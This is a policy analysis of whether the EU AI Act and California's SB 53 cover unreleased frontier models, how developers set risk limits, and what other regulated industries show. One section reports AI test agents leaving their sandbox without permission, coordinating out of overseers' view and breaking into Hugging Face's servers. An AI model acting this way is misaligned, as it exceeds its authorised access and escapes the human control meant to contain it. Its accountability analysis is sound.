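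Two more clauses concern systems. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, meaning anyone there who uses a system under their own authority. It does not exclude companies that use their own systems. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff.

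These clauses alone would change little for a frontier developer. An internal coding assistant is rarely a high-risk system, so the developer would have almost no duties for it under the Act. The duties that matter here, especially those in Article 55, apply to the model rather than the system built on it. Lawyers who want to apply them to an unreleased model have to show that it counts as placed on the market.

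Recital 97 offers a way to cover internal models. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for coverage. A frontier model is of limited use to employees until someone connects it to code, data and computers, which creates a system. Once staff in the EU start using that system, the model counts as placed on the market under the recital, and Article 55 applies.

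The argument has two weak points. First, EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, and Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service. Second, Recital 97 contains an exclusion that a developer's lawyers would probably rely on first. The duties for models do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

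The European Commission does not accept that a model is outside the Act simply because it has never left the company. Pistillo points out that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Read together with the recital, "internal processes" probably means those that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights.

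Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which "placing on the market" includes any use in the provider's own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity in a similar way. But this reading fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of the words, and Pistillo concedes that it would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

The Act's purpose gives some further support to the view that it covers internal models. If internal general-purpose models were exempt, the Act could apply to a company's weaker, specialised in-house systems but not to its most capable models. That would be odd, but legislators may have accepted it, since they gave general-purpose models lighter duties than high-risk systems.

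### Exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts systems and models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also writes marketing copy or product code does not qualify. Under Recital 25, any other system remains subject to the Act even if people use it for research.

The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for the difference in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which has lighter rules for scientific experiments that use less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Under REACH, product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, training a small model to deceive so that researchers can study deception in isolation would be scientific research, while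 making the company's training runs more efficient would be product-oriented.

The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is a large experiment, yet its purpose is plainly scientific. EU data protection law also treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A discovery from basic research may also end up in the company's next product. Even so, the word "solely" keeps the exemption narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), written for machine-learning researchers, also argues that the Act applies to research more often than they realise, partly because ordinary publication practices can trigger it.

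Article 2(8) gives developers a stronger defence because it excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that these definitions leave a structural gap because lawmakers had finished models in mind and did not foresee that a model could do serious damage during testing.

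Pistillo argues that the exclusion ends when internal use begins. Article 2(8) exempts the work that produces a system, and a system that employees rely on every day is no longer just being developed. It is hard to tell when internal use begins, because staff often test a model by giving it real tasks.

### Three cases

The law most clearly covers in-house use of a model that the company has also released, because the model is on the market and Article 55 covers risks from its development and use. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and applies the duties throughout. The company can't exempt the copy its employees use. If engineers retrain that copy or remove its safeguards, the Commission's approach suggests that it is still a version of the same model.

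An unreleased model that runs a company's coding tools is the hardest case. If employees in the EU use the tools, the company has probably put a system into service, and under Recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market. The research exemption would not apply, because the tools are used to make the company's products. The company could still argue that coding is a purely internal process. That would be difficult if the model writes much of the software the company sells, and easier if only a few engineers use it occasionally. The Act probably applies, but no court has confirmed this.

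The company could weaken the case against it by letting only its American staff use the model. The clause on output might still cover the coding system if people in the EU used the code. But Recital 97 requires the provider to have made the system available on the market or put it into service, and the Act defines both by reference to the EU. The Act could therefore cover the system without Article 55 applying to the model inside it. This would give a developer a legal reason to keep its European staff from using its most capable model.

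Under Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model, a prototype that the company only tests is mostly outside the Act. If the company later releases the prototype, it will have to show that it dealt with the risks during development, so the Act may influence the tests indirectly. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this power may not apply to a prototype that will never be released. Article 2(8)'s exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, by which the Act means planned trials outside the laboratory, such as trying out a system in a hospital. The article makes no similar exception for a laboratory test that harms outsiders by accident.

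### The break-in at Hugging Face

Such a test went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it used only internally. AI agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

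The table combines Axios' account with the dates in Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents going online without permission and communicating through an improvised message board | Let training continue, according to Huxiu |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the agents' message board | Decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
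| 8–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another internal alert led to evidence against OpenAI's own agents | Investigated |
| 21 July | OpenAI identified itself as the source | Accepted responsibility publicly |
| 5 August | Security specialists met at the Black Hat conference | Described how the agents had worked together since May |
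| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page review | Published its own 37-page report |

In its July disclosure, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). The August report disclosed the warning signs from May and June and conceded that some could have led to an earlier response.

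None of these decisions was about releasing a product. The most important one, on 27 June, was a judgement about acceptable risk, made by the staff who happened to be on call. Colleagues had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, and that alone was a reason to stop and check the test environment, even though the on-call staff could not know that an attack on another company would begin eleven days later.

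The independent review does not establish who should have acted earlier, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, not the decisions in May and June.

### How authorities responded

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. The Commission later sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic under Article 91 of the AI Act. Constantin reports that the Office, in its first requests to developers, also asked whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Cornelißen.

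The attack prompted Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill because Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI that officials could apply. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorisation, so it fits a human intruder better than a company that says it never intended what its agents did.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena some weeks later. Such state investigations are usually based on consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. These laws can apply whether or not a model was on the market, but they were not designed to judge how a laboratory contains its experiments.

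### Did Article 55 apply?

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Next Web sees a gap because OpenAI named its internal research model as the main driver of the attack and had never placed it on the market. If Article 55 applies only to models on the market, it may not apply to that model.

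*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the law's scope. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

The case for applying Article 55 rests partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI had released by late August. Under the Commission's view of the lifecycle, OpenAI's duties for Sol included its development. On the same view, those duties could extend to the research model if it came from the same pre-training run as a released model. If the cloud infrastructure that the agents entered also hosted released models, OpenAI had a duty to protect those models regardless of the research model's status.

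OpenAI's best defence is Article 2(8), because it was testing the models rather than using them for company work. The defence is strong for the research model but weaker for Sol. It also fits the Hugging Face attack better than it would fit an accident with an internal tool that employees already depended on.

The incident must also be severe enough to trigger Article 55, which requires companies to report "serious incidents". The Act defines these by results such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether stolen code repositories meet that test is debatable. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, reached the threshold. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to take account of "near misses", a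 category not found in the Act.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can report one without conceding that Article 55 applies. OpenAI's reports are therefore weak evidence of what the law required. Its reporting has also been uneven. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no official report on an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Accounts of the wiki incident conflict: Hennis and Cornelißen write that the Commission confirmed a report on 7 September, while Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

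The Commission may also have difficulty penalising OpenAI for decisions made in May, June and July, because its power to impose fines under Article 55 began only after the attack.

### What would settle the question

The quickest step would be for the Commission to issue new guidelines stating which internal processes it considers essential under Recital 97, when testing becomes use, and whether a model that only American staff use can fall under Article 55. Developers would then know what the AI Office expects. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company could still argue that the Commission had gone beyond the Act.

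Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. A case could begin if the Commission fined a developer over an internal model and the developer challenged the decision. A national court hearing a damages claim could also refer the question to the Court. Either route would probably take years. As long as companies keep answering the Commission's questions voluntarily, no challenge to the Commission will reach the Court.

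An amendment could be clearer than guidelines or a court ruling. If legislators added "putting into service" to the words on general-purpose models in Article 2(1)(a), Article 55 would cover an unreleased model that runs internal tools in the EU, and lawyers would no longer need Recital 97 to reach that result. Covering prototypes would require a further change, because Article 2(8) expressly excludes testing before market entry, and neither guidelines nor a court can remove that exclusion. Legislators could limit it to tests that stay contained, or require developers to report any test in which a model gains access to outside systems. Either rule could still be challenged as exceeding the EU's internal market powers.

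## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even when the law clearly covers a model, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Sometimes lawmakers set the limit themselves, and companies cannot change it. Dutch law, for instance, forbids new homes near a chemical plant wherever a person who stayed all year would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by an accident at the plant.

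Lawmakers can instead make a company choose its own level of acceptable risk and keep to it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, so a developer that accepts a chance of 1 in 100 a year can comply, as can one that accepts 1 in 100,000. The acceptance criteria in the EU's Code of Practice leave developers a similar choice.

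### Legal tests without a number

Many safety laws give no number but tell the company how hard it must try to reduce a risk.

The strictest test requires a maker to reduce risks "as far as possible", wording that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used for high-risk systems. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the wording to medical device law, where the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let makers weigh costs. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when a maker could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep any cost analysis in a separate document. The current medical device regulation is milder, because a maker need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and risks.

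"As low as reasonably practicable" is a test best known from British workplace safety law. It allows a company to skip a safety measure only if the burden, including cost, is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove.

In Article 9, the final AI Act replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", and the Act does not define when the remaining risk is "acceptable". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the article as requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Other lawyers think it permits ordinary cost–benefit analysis, in which a provider needs a safeguard only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

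### One system under five rules

Suppose a developer estimates that its system has a 10 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident with €10 billion of damage. The expected damage is therefore €10 million a year. The developer could add three safeguards, in this order:

- Automatic monitoring costs €2 million a year and lowers the chance to 6 in 10,000, which avoids €4 million of expected damage.
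- Isolating the system from other networks costs €6 million and lowers the chance to 4 in 10,000, which avoids another €2 million.
- Having people check every action costs €50 million and lowers the chance to 3 in 10,000, which avoids another €1 million.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Remaining chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own limit of 10 in 10,000 | Nothing more | 10 in 10,000 |
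| Cost–benefit analysis | Add monitoring | 6 in 10,000 |
| As low as reasonably practicable, if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit | Add monitoring and isolation | 4 in 10,000 |
| As far as possible, ignoring cost | Add all three safeguards | 3 in 10,000 |
| A legal limit of 1 in 10,000 | Keep the system off the market | None |

A provider that had to make the risk "acceptable" could argue for any of the first three answers, depending on how a court read the word.

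The answers also depend on the developer's risk estimates. If every probability in the example were ten times higher, isolation would pass the cost–benefit test. Human checks would cost only five times their benefit, so the "as low as reasonably practicable" test would require them. The system would also exceed the developer's own limit, even with all three safeguards. Because frontier models have caused few past disasters, experts can easily disagree about their risks by more than a factor of ten. Whoever makes the estimates therefore strongly influences the outcome, whichever test the law uses.

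### Public values or managers' judgement

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, because it depends on how much people value a system's benefits and the interests it threatens. They quote the Commission, which calls this decision "an eminently political responsibility". A company's engineers have no mandate to make it for the public, and the company saves money if they resolve doubts in its favour. Handing the decision to standards bodies would not help much, because their members are mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights.

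Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. They accept that Google may have been too cautious before, but they think competition is the wrong reason to change. They want regulators to guide these judgements and affected groups to have a say. The European Parliament proposed that providers involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", but the final Article 9 does not include this.

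Other lawyers worry more about what courts will do after an accident. People who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and to judge a decision by its result. If developers expect this from judges, they may abandon useful products. These lawyers propose borrowing the business judgement rule from company law, which stops courts from second-guessing directors who acted in good faith and on adequate information. A court would ask whether the developer had gathered enough evidence, recorded its reasons and given the right people responsibility. It would also check that the developer had not picked only the measurements that made its system look safe, but it would not decide for itself whether the risk had been acceptable.

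The business judgement rule was designed for decisions about shareholders' money, and shareholders choose to invest and can vote for directors. People harmed by an AI system may have had no such choice or vote. Supporters of the proposal accept this difference but reply that hindsight distorts both kinds of case. That is a good reason to be lenient about a developer's estimate of a risk, but a weak reason to let the developer choose the limit. Under the rule, a company that carefully documented a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and accepted it could pass review. The two positions can be combined. A regulator could set the limit in advance, after consulting the public, and a court could later ask only whether the developer had made an honest and informed estimate that its system met the limit.

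### How developers have changed their own limits

A self-imposed limit constrains a company less if the company can easily change it. All three leading American developers have revised their frameworks since the start of 2025.

| Date | Developer | Provision in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
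| March 2025 | Anthropic | A new threshold covers help to state weapons programmes, and separate thresholds cover automating junior research work and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk, and OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | The security standard for its more dangerous models no longer covers theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights |
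| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A new threshold covers harmful manipulation, and safety reviews extend to some large-scale internal use |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The unilateral commitment to pause is gone |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | A separate framework covers Californian and EU law |

Some of these changes were smaller than they sounded. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now release "high risk" models with suitable precautions. But the old ratings measured risk after safeguards were applied, and the new ones measure what a model can do without them, so a very capable model with strong safeguards could have qualified for release under either version.

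OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it adjust its safeguards only if it says so publicly, judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. That is narrower than Fortune's summary, in which OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model because a competitor had done so. Even so, such a clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's limits. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also take account of what competitors do.

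OpenAI loosened its framework more clearly when it dropped persuasion. It reasoned that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and chose to handle it through usage rules and monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the earlier version's highest level of persuasion risk described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He did not think society could cope with such a model even with advance warning.

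Anthropic made its May 2025 change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. The timing invites suspicion, since Anthropic may have weakened the standard so that it could meet it. It may also have learned, while implementing the standard, that stopping a determined insider was harder than it had assumed.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that each of the three developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds that companies tend to put releasing a model ahead of commitments that conflict with it. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its record shows little about how often companies keep their promises. Google DeepMind, for instance, made its framework stricter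 in September 2025.

OpenAI's thresholds slowed its work on Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and said it had held back one large training run until 28 August. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added other layers of protection to catch what the model did not refuse.

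OpenAI then judged that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. The framework doesn't specify what refusal rate or how much remaining risk would have been unacceptable. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became this capable. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it, so OpenAI assessed Astra against thresholds it had already decided to revise.

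### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "high" in cybersecurity, one level below "critical". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "high" level but could not rule it out, so it activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

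The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out one of those safeguards and might therefore have broken SB 53. The dispute concerns two neighbouring cells of a table in the Preparedness Framework. One cell lists what OpenAI requires for a model with high cyber capability, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that does harm on its own, without a malicious user. The cell contains no further condition.

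One risk described in the other cell is that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and other technical controls. OpenAI wrote that this risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project interpreted the framework to mean that the high cyber rating alone required the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report.

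OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. According to Nolan, it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the safety report itself, the new model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the framework was unambiguous.

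The text favours the Midas Project's reading, since OpenAI put the condition in its description of a risk but not in the requirement. Elsewhere, the framework includes a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument when assessing the safeguards, rather than treating it as a reason to skip them. OpenAI's reading is still understandable, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape control. The requirement also concerns large-scale use inside the company, so even on the Midas Project's reading, a breach would depend on how OpenAI was using the model internally.

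No court has ruled on the wording. SB 53 allows penalties that could reach millions of dollars, but California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

By then OpenAI had published a new text, the Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), which is now its official framework under SB 53. Its highest cyber tier uses almost the same words as the "critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the new framework omits both the disputed safeguard and the rule on halting development of critical models. Instead, OpenAI promises to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. OpenAI can change the framework without any authority's permission, but it must publish material changes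 and its reasons within 30 days.

The Preparedness Framework remains company policy, and OpenAI may have wanted a separate document simply to cover Californian and EU law together. But having one makes a future breach of the halt rule harder to punish under SB 53. The attorney general might have to argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law also prohibits.

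An official who enforces a company's own framework has to establish what the company meant and what its model could do, often using the company's own tests for the latter. Lawmakers could make the first task easier by borrowing the contract law rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. This rule would have helped the Midas Project, but it would also give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, because precise promises are easier to break.

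### Flexible limits or a legal minimum

The best argument for flexible limits is that the tests used to set limits go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. If a law had defined dangerous models by their ExploitBench scores, the legislature would already have had to amend it. Strict limits can also encourage concealment, as the medical device makers' separate cost documents suggest.

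ARI replies that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It would use developers' expertise but give government the final say, because companies that benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. The law could require developers to make catastrophic risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a regulator could update what this means as tests improve. Developers could still choose their safeguards and set stricter limits, but they could no longer follow a rival below the legal minimum.

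OpenAI has moved partway towards formal requirements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, it wrote, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But it doubted that AI developers could match the rigour of those industries, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability. If that is right, a legal minimum would for now have to prescribe safeguards for particular capabilities, since nobody could reliably show that a model met a numerical limit.

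Regulators could test whether a numerical risk limit is enforceable by giving several independent teams the same evidence about a model and asking each to estimate the risk. If the estimates agreed within a factor of two or three, the limit might be enforceable. If they differed a thousandfold, a company could satisfy almost any limit by choosing experts who give low estimates.

Developers' records would help to show whether they have used their flexibility for safety or for convenience. An investigator could check which test results managers had seen before each change to a framework. If companies usually loosened a limit just before a model would have crossed it, the case for a legal minimum would be strong. The case would be weaker if they had tightened limits about as often, or if outside reviewers with the same results had agreed with the looser limits.

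## What other industries show about regulating management decisions

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether regulation can improve decisions inside a company, but governments have tried this for decades in other industries, including food, medical devices, aviation, banking and nuclear power.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes regulation of a company's management from more familiar rules, which prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, or limit a result, such as the mercury leaving a chimney. Management-based regulation requires a company to find its own hazards, choose measures against them and check that the measures work. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), nearly all Western AI regulation up to then was of this type, whether mandatory or voluntary. The Code of Practice and California's SB 53 largely follow the same approach.

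Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation is most useful when companies differ too much for a single technical rule and regulators cannot easily measure the harm. Both conditions hold for AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend it for AI mainly because the technology varies so much and changes so fast. But a regulator who cannot measure the harm will also struggle to tell whether a company's planning has reduced it.

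### Planning duties in food and chemicals

An American meat plant has to work out what could contaminate its products at each stage, identify the points where it can control each hazard, and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It doesn't need approval for this plan, but inspectors can read it and the plant's records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that foodborne illness fell after similar rules took effect, though they add that good results are never guaranteed.

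Massachusetts requires less of companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals. They must write a plan to reduce their use, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but they do not have to carry it out.

Thirteen other states adopted broadly similar planning laws. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those subject to the laws with those that were not. Factories subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases by about 30% more than comparable factories elsewhere, and were more likely to change their production to avoid creating the pollution. However, the effect was detectable for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

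One explanation is that managers solve the easy problems first. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 American report on dangerous industries, warns that planning can then become a paperwork exercise. Some people in the offshore oil industry call this "pencil-whipping", which means producing extensive documents that have little to do with practice. Small chemical companies have also stored hazardous chemicals off-site, sometimes in unsafe conditions, to stay below a regulatory threshold.

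The factories reported the pollution data themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The benefit also depends on what a company changes. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* estimates that the average project to reduce pollution at its source cut releases of the targeted chemicals by 9–16% in the year the factory carried it out. Switching raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect.

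Bennear and Coglianese (2012), in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, conclude that flexible rules sometimes work to some degree, and ask whether the gains justify using them more. The evidence is even weaker for frontier AI, because these studies measured routine pollution. The National Academies note that preventing everyday injuries may have little effect on the causes of an explosion.

### Safety plans that need approval

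Britain introduced a stricter system for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, each installation needs a safety case, a document often several hundred pages long that sets out the major hazards and how the operator controls them. The operator needs the regulator to accept the safety case, and breaks the law if it then departs from it.

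The regulator therefore has a say in when work begins. The operator still judges how much risk is acceptable, but the law requires it to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and officials can challenge its reasoning. Officials do not choose where the operator drills, just as the AI Office does not choose what a developer researches.

This kind of regulation takes many experts. The British regulator reviews about 100 safety cases a year with specialists in fields from well engineering to diving, and bills operators for the specialists' time. In 2015 its inspections and investigations found more than 750 breaches, but it issued only 35 enforcement notices and resolved the other cases in other ways. Norway's regulator places teams in operators' onshore control rooms, where they can see whether staff follow the approved plan.

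Nobody can easily show how many disasters these systems have prevented, because disasters are rare and most large operators had safety procedures before the law required them.

### Medical devices

Product law regulates design work most extensively in the medical device industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that design faults had caused about 44% of the quality problems behind device recalls from 1983 to 1989. Checking finished devices against their specifications could not catch these faults, because the specifications were wrong. In 1990 Congress let the FDA regulate the design process, and the agency issued rules on it in 1996.

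These rules, called design controls, start with a written plan. A company developing an insulin pump, for example, must write down what patients need from the pump, turn those needs into technical requirements, and test whether the design meets them. It must then test whether the pump works for its users, because a pump can meet every requirement and still confuse a patient. The company must also review the design at set stages and keep a file of the results. The 1996 rules required each review to include at least one person who was not directly responsible for the work under review.

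EU law also requires a medical device maker to have a named person with relevant qualifications who makes sure that the company checks devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date and reports serious incidents. The company may not penalise this person for doing the job properly, but the law does not expressly give them a veto over a launch.

FDA inspectors can read design files, test results and complaints. Until February 2026, they generally could not demand the minutes of management's quality reviews or the company's internal audit reports, and had to accept a manager's written confirmation that these existed. The FDA had exempted these records because it feared that companies would write less candid reports if inspectors could read them. It dropped the exemption as part of a move to an international standard.

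The FDA's design controls influence how much risk a company accepts, since it must justify the risks it leaves in a device. They also delay a release until the tests are complete. But the FDA said in 1996 that the controls did not apply to early concepts and feasibility studies, so the company still decides its research direction. Separate rules on clinical trials let the agency stop some research once it involves patients.

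A company can hide fraud from the inspectors of its quality system, as the French breast implant maker PIP did. For years it filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved its quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not inspect the implants or the purchase records that might have exposed the fraud. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits too.

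### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Under a system introduced in 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 of them worked on certification, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

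The arrangement gave people who knew the aircraft a legal duty to the public, but Boeing still controlled their careers. A US House of Representatives committee investigating the two 737 MAX crashes obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure. The committee also found that several of these employees knew about a simulator test of the new flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a fault in the software. The pilot considered the result catastrophic, but nobody told the FAA.

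Boeing's managers also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as nearly identical to the older 737, and its new software as a minor change. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

In 2020, Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and by allowing it to fine manufacturers for pressuring those employees. Congress also ordered the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems, as airlines already did. Under the FAA's 2024 rule, a large manufacturer must name an executive who is accountable for safety, look for hazards, check whether its safety measures work and let employees report problems confidentially. Manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

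Boeing had already set up such a system voluntarily. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The next month, a group of experts appointed under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently, and that many employees were confused by the new system. A company can therefore have the procedures the rule requires without its workers using them.

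The FAA controlled the pace more directly. It grounded the MAX for 20 months after the second crash. After the door accident, it capped production at 38 planes a month, and it didn't raise the cap to 42 until October 2025. Certification also limits acceptable risk, with numerical targets for many failures. But no regulator reviewed Boeing's 2011 decision, made under pressure from a competing Airbus, to update an old design instead of developing a new one. That decision helped create the handling problem that the software was meant to solve.

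### Banks

Bank supervision comes closer to regulating a company as a whole, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan use it as a model for AI. Examiners work at the largest American banks all year. They read internal reports, question managers and give the banks confidential instructions to correct weaknesses. In 2014 a federal bank regulator told large national banks to state in writing how much risk they would take, with numerical limits where possible. Each bank's board had to approve the statement at least once a year, and an independent risk executive had to monitor whether the bank kept to it.

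There is some evidence that closer supervision helps. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that are not among the largest in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks took less risk and had more stable earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

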